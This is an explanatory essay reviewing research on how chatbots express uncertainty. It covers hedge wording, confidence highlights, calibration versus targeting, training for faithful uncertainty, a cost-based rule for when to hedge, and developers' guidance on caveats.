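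The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
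| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short-answer trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their ordinary prose didn't convey it.

The finding that people overestimate accuracy may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to more accurate models would overestimate accuracy on this set even if their expectations were reasonable. The AUC result doesn't have this problem because it depends on how people ranked the answers, not on how high their ratings were overall.

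In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". It also rose with length, so a long explanation can undo some of the effect of a hedge. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra words didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies).

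The researchers then reanalyzed their data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the hedge a person saw happened to fit the model's confidence on that question. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is encouraging, but it can't show whether people would learn to rely on the hedges, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently hedged this way.

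Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped people judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants answered these questions after seeing the model's answer, and most had no expertise in the subjects. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

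Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, and many did, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. People who read a hedge learn that an answer may be wrong but not what the right answer is, so a hedge helps most when they can check another source.

### Coloured highlights and references

A chatbot can also show its confidence visually. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several displays on 4,927 Americans, who each read nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Some people saw passages highlighted in green where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Others saw reference links, and a comparison group saw the plain answers.

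On a seven-point scale, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points and references raised it by 0.091. References raised trust just as much when the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. These effects are small, but the result for references is troubling because people seem to have treated the presence of links as evidence without checking where they led.

Li and Aral say that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but their data support this only for low confidence. No group saw green (high-confidence) highlights alone. The highlighting group saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange (low-confidence) highlights, and the orange-only answers scored 0.338 points lower. If each version made up about half of the answers, those with both colours scored about 0.01 points above plain answers (−0.157 + 0.338/2), and the orange-only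 answers scored about 0.33 points below. So the orange highlights seem to account for the whole fall in trust, and the green ones may have offset some of their effect.

The fall in trust may also have been appropriate, because the researchers used orange to mark claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, and they intended readers to trust those claims less. But people also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted page than on a plain one, which is less reassuring. The highlighted answers had no links, so readers who doubted a passage couldn't click through to check it and may have just lowered their rating and moved on.

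### When assurance sounds like doubt

There are good reasons to expect that a sign of high confidence will sometimes lower trust, though the highlighting experiment doesn't show this. If a friend says, "The shop shuts at six," you will probably believe her, but if she says, "I'm absolutely certain the shop shuts at six," you may wonder why she needed to add that. People normally state facts without saying how certain they are, so doing so suggests that someone might have doubted the claim.

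Marking some sentences as reliable can also make readers doubt the others. "TRUE" tags on news stories made people less willing to share the untagged ones, and a green highlight could similarly reduce trust in the plain text around it.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on assertive wording. 304 Americans rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or assertive ("undoubtedly"). The table shows how far beliefs moved towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and how often they moved away from it. The second column is calculated from the paper's counts.

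| Wording | Average movement towards the AI | Moved away from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 23% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 18% |
| Assertive | 13.2 | 17% |

Plain wording changed people's views the most. Compared with hedged wording, it also made them more likely to change sides, but assertive wording did not. Wu and colleagues compared plain and assertive wording only with hedged wording, not with each other, so the difference between plain (15.6) and assertive (13.2) is only suggestive.

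The AI was always right in the factual task, so every hedge was needless. Some were absurd, such as answering "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" when asked where the 2016 Olympics took place, with an encyclopaedia as the source. If the hedges made people less willing to accept correct answers, they did harm. Hedges helped in the experiment on medical questions because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Both studies found that hedges weaken an answer's influence, and whether that is good depends on whether the answer is correct.

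People were also more likely to change sides when responses included more facts, statistics and citations. This resembles the effect of length in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but here the added detail was relevant evidence, so people had more reason to be persuaded by it.

People misread which side the AI was on about 10% of the time. The rate was similar for all three kinds of wording, so hedges don't seem to have made the responses harder to understand.

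### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether a hedge has the same effect in different languages. They recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

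When the AI's reply opened with strong confidence, people relied on it 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. People also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. The same people answered in both languages, so differences between national groups can't explain this.

Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely than English speakers do. If speakers attach "I think" to most of what they say, even when they are sure, listeners learn little from it. So a chatbot that translates its English hedges word for word into Japanese will probably sound more confident than its designers intended. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but people tended to discount the hedges, which reduced their effect.

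Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong but confident answer by multiplying the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the comparison between languages is more informative than either figure alone. Newer models will have different error rates, but how people interpret "maybe" in Japanese will probably change more slowly.

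### Doubt in a long answer

The experiments so far used short answers or single questions. A long answer may contain 40 claims, several of them doubtful, and a reader has time to check only a few. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for long answers that highlights phrases, and sometimes the relation between two statements, and ranks them by how much they need checking. Clicking a highlight opens a card that explains the reason for doubt and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify.

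The researchers compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both. They had to prepare AI-written texts for a teammate and could check only five items in each.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
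| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it is uncertain whether it helped them reach the right verdict, since a study of 18 people could easily miss a real ten-point improvement.

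One participant said of the simpler display, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" A card stating that the model might have confused two locations gave people something specific to look up. Ten of the 18 participants said the tool helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. Participants took the main recommended action in only 48% of their checks, so they weren't simply obeying the tool.

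The study can't show which feature of U-Lens caused the difference. U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text, ranked them, gave reasons and suggested actions, while the simpler display did none of these. Better ranking alone might account for most of the reduction in checks.

U-Lens also led some people to neglect text it hadn't marked. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This resembles the implied truth effect, except that the marks come from the tool rather than a fact-checker. Others found the cards too long, and eight of the 18 said the explanations contained too much information or were repetitive. An explanation that covers every doubt can become so long that people skim it.

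### Four ways to hedge one claim

Suppose the cat owner told the chatbot only that her plant is "a lily with white flowers", which isn't enough to tell whether it is a peace lily. The chatbot could express this uncertainty in several ways.

| Format | Wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "One bite probably doesn't need a vet." | She may read "probably" as 60% or as 95% |
| A percentage | "There's about a 90% chance that one bite doesn't need a vet." | She doesn't learn what the other 10% consists of |
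| A reason for doubt | "One bite probably doesn't need a vet, but I can't tell whether this is a peace lily or a true lily." | She may not know how to find out |
| A pointer to what to check | "Look at the plant's label. If it says *Spathiphyllum*, one bite probably doesn't need a vet. If it says *Lilium*, ring one now." | It covers only the possibilities it names |

The single word is quick to read and is probably enough for a question about a film's release date. Here it leaves out the most important fact, that the doubt concerns a plant that can destroy a cat's kidneys.

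The percentage is more precise, and research on official statistics suggests that giving a number need not reduce trust much. But Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty. The owner may not know whether 90% is the chance that this cat will be fine or the share of similar answers that turn out right. The number is also only as good as the chatbot's ability to estimate it. Percentages suit people who must compare many uncertain claims, such as an analyst deciding which of 50 figures to check first. A 10% chance of something unspecified is hard to use when making a single frightening decision.

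The owner learns from the reason for doubt that the answer depends on the kind of lily. If she knows which kind she has, she can settle the question immediately.

The pointer adds an easy way to resolve the doubt. The experiments indirectly support this format, since hedges made people more accurate when they could look things up but not when they had only their own knowledge. However, none of these experiments compared all four formats, and U-Lens gave reasons and pointers together. A pointer can also create false security. Daylilies are dangerous to cats too, but they would be labelled *Hemerocallis*, which this pointer doesn't mention. An owner who checks for *Lilium*, doesn't find it and relaxes would be worse off than one who had read only "probably". A safer version would tell the owner to ring a vet unless the plant is labelled *Spathiphyllum*.

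Sometimes there is nothing useful to check. If the label is missing and the owner can't send a photograph, telling her to check the label only wastes her time. The chatbot should give the reason for its doubt and recommend calling the vet, because an unnecessary call does far less harm than a missed case of lily poisoning.

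## Calibrated hedging: when a hedge carries information

A chatbot can word a hedge well and still attach it to the wrong claim. Suppose it gives the cat owner a correct answer about peace lilies but says it isn't sure, then tells her without a hedge that daylilies are harmless, which is false. She will doubt the correct answer and trust the dangerous one. Better wording can't fix this, because the chatbot has misjudged which of its claims is doubtful.

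### Calibration and targeting

If a chatbot is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers that begin "I'm 70% sure" should be right. Targeting is how well it hedges its wrong answers and leaves its right ones unhedged. A chatbot can be good at one without being good at the other.

Suppose two chatbots each get 70 out of 100 answers right. Chatbot A puts "I'm 70% sure" in front of every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same hedge. Chatbot B puts "60% sure" before every right answer and "50% sure" before every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since its "60%" answers are always right and its "50%" answers are always wrong, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake.

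Chatbot B is also easier to fix. Its developer could replace "60% sure" with "I'm sure" and "50% sure" with "I don't know", and the hedges would then be accurate as well as useful. Relabelling would not help Chatbot A, because its wording contains no information about any particular answer.

Real models show the same split. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of how confident various hedges sound, and used the ratings to score the wording of models' answers to factual questions. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions. A lower calibration error is better, and so is a higher AUC, for which 0.5 is chance.

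| Model and instruction | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B, question only | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B, told to hedge when unsure | 0.19 | 0.70 |

When given only the question, Qwen was better calibrated than GPT-5 mini, but its wording barely helped identify errors. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the AUC counts "I don't know" as zero confidence while the calibration error excludes such replies. GPT-5 mini's lead in AUC also disappeared on an easier set of questions, where it scored 0.54.

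A simple instruction to hedge when unsure improved both measures for both models. So the models' default answers left out some available information about their errors, and most users never think to ask for it.

### How much a hedge tells a reader

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted the hedges users would see without asking. They put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights, including two of Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

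Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which measures how strongly a hedge points to an error. A ratio of 1 would mean that hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, as footers are. Multiplying the ratio by the overall odds of error gives the odds that a hedged answer is wrong. About 44% of all the models' answers were wrong, so the overall odds were roughly 0.8 to 1. A hedge raises them to about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of error.

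The hypothetical model in the last column makes errors just as often but places its hedges much better.

| | Models in the study | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 24.7% | 80% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 11.1% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 2.2 | 8 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 64.0% | 86% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 40.2% | 15% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for the models in the study, because 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. A reader who checked every hedged answer and trusted the rest would accept all of those errors. With the hypothetical model, she would accept only a fifth of its errors.

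The value of a hedge also depends on the chatbot's overall error rate. If the models in the study made errors on only 5% of questions and hedged at the same rates, about 10% of hedged answers and 4% of unhedged ones would be wrong. Even the hypothetical model's hedged answers would be wrong only 30% of the time. Most hedged answers from an accurate chatbot will therefore be right, however well the developer targets the hedges, and the false-alarm effect may teach users to ignore them. A developer can't avoid this entirely, but can choose wording that matches the error rate. If 30% of hedged answers are wrong, "This may be wrong, so check it" is fair, but "I don't think this is right" overstates the chance of error.

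The models' wording failed most clearly on the incomplete questions. One question asked for the tribe of the chief Geronimo, and its incomplete version asked, "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can answer that without asking which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They guessed on the rest, and 52.0% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the complete questions. But they hedged wrong guesses about as often as other wrong answers (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or said that something was missing.

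The cat owner is in this situation when she writes that her plant is "a lily with white flowers". If a chatbot guesses that she means a peace lily and doesn't say so, its reply will look the same as if she had named the species.

These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The middle level of the coding scheme included weak hedges such as "likely" along with plain statements, so some "unhedged" answers expressed a little doubt. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats, and 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring again. The study included none of the leading commercial chatbots. The likelihood ratio of 2.2 is evidence that unprompted hedges can be a weak signal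 in recent models, but the ratio may not be the same for all of them.

### Hedges on the wrong turns

A weak signal might still be better than none if hedging a correct answer does little damage. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a human could see a target pattern and told an AI which pieces to place. The AI could see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern, so if the human asked for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces matched, the AI might well place the wrong one.

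The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the UK, who took the human player's side and said whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages. In the original version, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. A second version added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more versions kept the description and added hedges to some moves. In one, the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, the hedge appeared whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high.

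The table compares acceptance with the description alone and with the description plus hedges.

| Type of move | Description only | With hedges | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedges only on errors** | | | |
| Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% | Yes |
| Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% | Descriptive only |
| Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% | No |
| **Hedges from the AI's own uncertainty** | | | |
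| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% | No |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% | Descriptive only |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% | Descriptive only |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% | Descriptive only |

When hedges appeared only on errors, people rejected many more of the hedged errors and accepted nearly as many right moves as before. They did about as well as another group who could see the AI's board.

The AI's own hedges seem to have done harm on correct moves, where acceptance fell by 38 points. Poor targeting would produce this result, since people can't tell when a particular hedge is needless. Of the 42 moves that the AI's uncertainty picked out, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have been nearly as accurate.

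Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their results point in that direction but don't fully support the conclusion. With descriptions alone, people accepted right moves 21.5 points more often than wrong ones. With the AI's own hedges, this gap was 10.0 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The AI's hedges were, however, significantly worse than hedges placed only on errors, for which the gap was 37.3 points.

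Participants also judged recorded moves, so they couldn't ask the AI a question and see what it did next. The AI was wrong 64% of the time, which is unusual for an AI that people would work with. A more accurate AI would make more correct moves that could be hedged needlessly, so poor targeting would do more harm.

The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because the AI could confuse similar pieces without becoming much less certain. In separate tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, vaguer instructions made the models more uncertain, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty hardly changed. A model would often settle on one of the similar pieces with almost the same confidence as before, instead of dividing its belief among them. A chatbot that confuses two lilies might likewise give the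 owner advice for the wrong plant with no hedge, because its own estimate would not indicate a problem.

The description helped without any estimate of uncertainty. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, a statistically significant drop, and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. A person who reads which piece the AI placed can compare it with the one she had in mind. A chatbot could similarly write, "Assuming your plant is *Spathiphyllum*, one bite probably doesn't need a vet." If the owner knows her plant is *Lilium*, she will catch the error even if the chatbot was completely confident.

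### What an unhedged answer suggests

Once a chatbot hedges some answers, users may take an unhedged answer as a sign of high confidence, just as readers may take a missing "False" tag as a sign that someone has checked a story. By the same Bayesian reasoning, the extra trust an unhedged answer deserves depends on how well the hedges target wrong answers. For the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, a missing hedge should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of error only from 44% to 40%. For the hypothetical model, it should lower the estimate to 15%. The risk is that users will trust unhedged answers from models like those tested as much as they should trust the hypothetical model's.

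The usual evidence that users respond to hedges comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 25 Americans saw hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They relied on the reply, instead of choosing to look up the answer, about 10% of the time when it began with an expression of doubt, and nearly 90% of the time when it began with either an expression of certainty or a plain phrase such as "The answer is". Rathi and colleagues later used this design in several languages.

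So people treated plain wording as confident. But every participant saw all three kinds of opening, so the experiment can't show whether the hedges made the plain replies seem more certain. People might trust a plain answer just as much from a chatbot that never hedges. The participants also judged only the phrasing, without seeing the answers themselves, and 25 people is a very small sample.

The puzzle experiment is a better comparison, but its results are mixed. When hedges fell only on errors, acceptance of unhedged errors dropped from 51% to 37%, and people also thought the AI sounded less confident in those moves. First-person hedges seemed to cast doubt on unhedged answers in the same way in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. When hedges in the puzzle experiment followed the AI's own uncertainty, however, acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Neither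 change is strong evidence, because the researchers reported both only as descriptions of the data.

People readily treat plain wording as a sign of certainty, but it is unclear whether hedging some answers makes them trust the plain ones more. A developer who worries about this effect would do better to reduce unhedged errors than to hedge every answer, since hedging everything would remove whatever information the hedges contain.

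In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues let people learn from feedback. Groups of 25 answered 50 questions each, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI's hedges matched its errors, people learned the pattern within about 20 questions and then relied on confident answers 99% of the time and hedged ones about 1%.

For two other groups, the AI's wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions. In one group, it hedged right answers, and people's accuracy recovered to 98% once the hedges became reliable. In the other, it gave wrong answers confidently, and accuracy recovered only to 86%. Needless hedging therefore did less lasting harm than false confidence, but this was a short game with immediate feedback. The cat owner rarely learns whether an answer was right, so she would take much longer to learn what her chatbot's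 hedges mean, or to correct a mistaken view of them.

### Why models hedge badly

Initial training on text prediction teaches a language model how people write about doubt, but not necessarily when its own answers are uncertain. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports tests of small English, Japanese and Classical Chinese models that had no later training on human feedback. None expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The frequency of uncertain phrases seemed to follow the conventions of the training text. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where authors seldom write "I'm not sure", hardly ever used such phrases. The English model was GPT-2, from 2019, and much larger models may behave differently.

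Developers then train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty before this stage, and certainty more often than doubt after it. On one public reward model, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

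The human preference behind these scores was much milder. In the public comparison data the researchers examined, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Training may turn a slight dislike of hedges into a strong habit of avoiding them. The dislike may often be reasonable, since people comparing two correct answers have good reason to prefer the one without a needless caveat. But if they can't tell which answers are wrong, they will penalise useful hedges as well.

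Grading creates a similar incentive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5 mini, although it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time and GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors.

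Researchers had four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right. A company that adopted the method would give users fewer false answers but rank lower on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can decide whether to guess. Three of the four worked at OpenAI at the time, so one might suspect them of blaming the tests for their models' mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that false answers aren't inevitable, because models can abstain, and companies can reward abstention in their own training whatever the public rankings measure. But the arithmetic is right, and while buyers compare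 models by accuracy, each company has a reason to wait for its rivals to make their models more cautious.

A model may also estimate its uncertainty fairly well and then lose information when it puts the estimate into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers were the best calibrated, followed by how consistently they gave the same answer. Hedges such as "probably" came next, and stated percentages were the worst, even though they look more exact.

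In the same study, training models to follow instructions made their internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words and numbers.

Models have trouble choosing the right word even when they don't have to estimate anything. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and asked them to pick phrases such as "likely" or "highly uncertain" to describe them. The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But their choices often contradicted the order of the numbers, as when a model calls a less probable event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did worst at describing how uncertain a forecast was. Giving them the relevant statistics directly didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small,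 so the average result may not describe the best current ones.

### Training models to express their own doubt

Researchers have begun to train models for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence. They usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree. Getting the same date in nine replies out of ten suggests the model is fairly confident, while getting six different dates suggests it is mostly guessing.

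Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models in two stages. In the first, a model wrote several answers to each question and attached a confidence score to every sentence. It earned a reward when its scores matched its internal confidence, and smaller rewards for qualities such as accuracy. It also had to predict how well its scores would match. Let P be the predicted share of sentences with a faithful score and A the actual share. The quality of the prediction is

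Z = 1 − (P − A)²

For answers with better-than-average faithfulness, the researchers multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If the model had predicted such an answer's faithfulness perfectly, Z was 1, and the answer counted twice as much as it would with Z at 0. They expected a model to learn a skill faster if it could predict when it was doing well.

In the second stage, another model replaced the scores with suitable hedges and smoothed the text. The developer could change the style of the hedges for different users without repeating the compute-intensive first stage.

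The table shows average faithfulness across ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect. MetaFaith is an earlier method that uses special prompts, and FUT is a 2025 method that trains models on examples of hedged answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| New method, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
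| New method, confidence as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On the same scale, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with MetaFaith prompts. The small models' accuracy didn't fall, and the improvement carried over to mathematics and other subjects, even though the main training used only one set of trivia questions. Poor hedging therefore seems avoidable in language models, even small ones.

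After training, however, Qwen still got 43% of its answers wrong. Faithful hedges can mark errors that come from guessing, but not those that come from a stable false belief. If a model wrongly believes that daylilies are harmless and says so every time, its internal confidence is high, so a flat statement is faithful. The look-alike puzzle pieces produced errors much closer to this second kind.

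For Llama, an ordinary version of the training without the self-prediction step produced less faithful scores (0.77 instead of 0.84), but the model's internal confidence matched its accuracy better. Liu and colleagues say the right balance between these two goals depends on the use. For a user who wants to avoid mistakes, the match with accuracy matters more.

They also asked people to compare the new hedges with those from FUT, and people preferred the new ones about 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. That is encouraging, because repetitive hedges are easy to ignore. But the comparison didn't measure whether anyone relied on the answers more appropriately.

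### A rule for when to hedge

Even a model with a perfect estimate of its uncertainty would need to decide how much doubt is worth mentioning. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, H the harm if the user accepts it when it is wrong, and C the cost if she doubts it when it is right. A hedge is worthwhile when the expected harm of an accepted error exceeds the expected cost of needless doubt:

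p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a hedge:

p > C / (C + H)

The rule assumes that a hedge is about as likely to make the user check a right claim as a wrong one. This is reasonable if she can't tell whether a claim is right.

Suppose a user asks when a film came out, and a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. We invented the figures below and express harm in minutes so that we can compare it with the time it takes to check. The last two rows are based on a 2% chance that the chatbot is wrong.

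| | Film date | Child's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless doubt (C) | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Harm of an accepted error (H) | 2 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Hedge if the chance of error exceeds | 33% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm of an accepted error | 0.04 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Expected cost of needless doubt | 0.98 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

If the chatbot has a 2% chance of error on both the film date and the dose, it should state the date plainly and add a caution to the dose. Hedging only answers below 90% confidence would leave the dose without a caution, while hedging everything below 99% would add an unnecessary hedge to the date.

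The proposal for fairer exams leads to the same thresholds. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). Setting L equal to H / C gives 67% for the film and 99.9% for the dose. Their rule covers whether to answer, whereas a hedge gives the user the answer along with the doubt.

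No current model can reliably distinguish a 0.05% chance of error from a 0.2% chance, so in the dose example the chatbot would in practice hedge every dose. The hedge would then be a blanket disclaimer for medicine. A parent couldn't use it to tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one, and people would get used to it.

The chatbot can avoid this by using different words for high stakes and for real doubt. For every dose, it could name the most useful check, such as comparing the strength printed on the bottle with the strength it has assumed. It could save "I'm not sure" for answers it is less sure of than usual, so that the parent can take the phrase as a sign of real doubt.

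Another objection is that the rule permits a kind of dishonesty, because it lets a chatbot that is only 70% sure of a film date state it flatly when a mistake would do little harm. But C, the time lost to needless doubt, depends on the hedge as well as the topic. A user who reads "I think it was 1994" will seldom look it up, so C may be closer to a tenth of a minute. The threshold then falls to about 5%, and with a 30% chance of error the chatbot should add "I think". It should reserve a full explanation of its doubt for claims that could do real harm.

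The rule also treats each answer separately, although a needless hedge makes later hedges less effective. A developer could allow for this by raising C a little for every hedge.

### Developers' guidance and routine caveats

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an early 2025 version, including "Express uncertainty" and an instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Both are guideline-level rules, and the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that users and developers can override defaults at this level.

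That flexibility is useful because the right threshold for a hedge depends on the setting. A doctor may want every doubt spelled out, while someone writing a quiz for friends may not. But the same flexibility lets a company that builds a shopping assistant turn off expressions of doubt that might discourage customers. The company would gain from the sales and the customers would bear most of the harm from accepted errors, so the rule for hedging goes wrong when the party that chooses C is not the one that suffers H.

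A more general weakness is that the guidance sets priorities without numbers. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer. That ranking can't settle whether a model should guess at 60% confidence, because the decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining. Written guidance also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's rules already included "Express uncertainty" when it released GPT-5 mini, but Tao and colleagues found that the model's ordinary wording did little to separate right from wrong answers on two of their three sets of questions.

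Models warn people about dangers in the world much more often than about their own mistakes. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 50 questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. Between 90% and 99% of the answers contained a safety caveat, depending on how the users described themselves. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher didn't significantly reduce the rate. The same models hedged fewer than a quarter of their wrong factual answers. A warning about bleach is useful, but it gives the reader no information about whether the rest of the answer is right.

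The same distinction helps with medical disclaimers, such as the standard reminder that a chatbot isn't a doctor. There is a fair case for concern if a developer removes it, because a new user may not know how often chatbots make medical mistakes, and a fluent answer with no caveat sounds certain. H is also large in medicine, so even a reminder that works on one person in a hundred could be worth having.

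One reason not to worry about removing a standard disclaimer is that it applies equally to every answer and may deter a few people from following good advice. The effect of removing it depends mainly on what the developer puts in its place. Patients are probably better off if the chatbot now states its assumptions and marks which claims are uncertain, but if its answers stay the same, they lose a weak protection and gain almost nothing.
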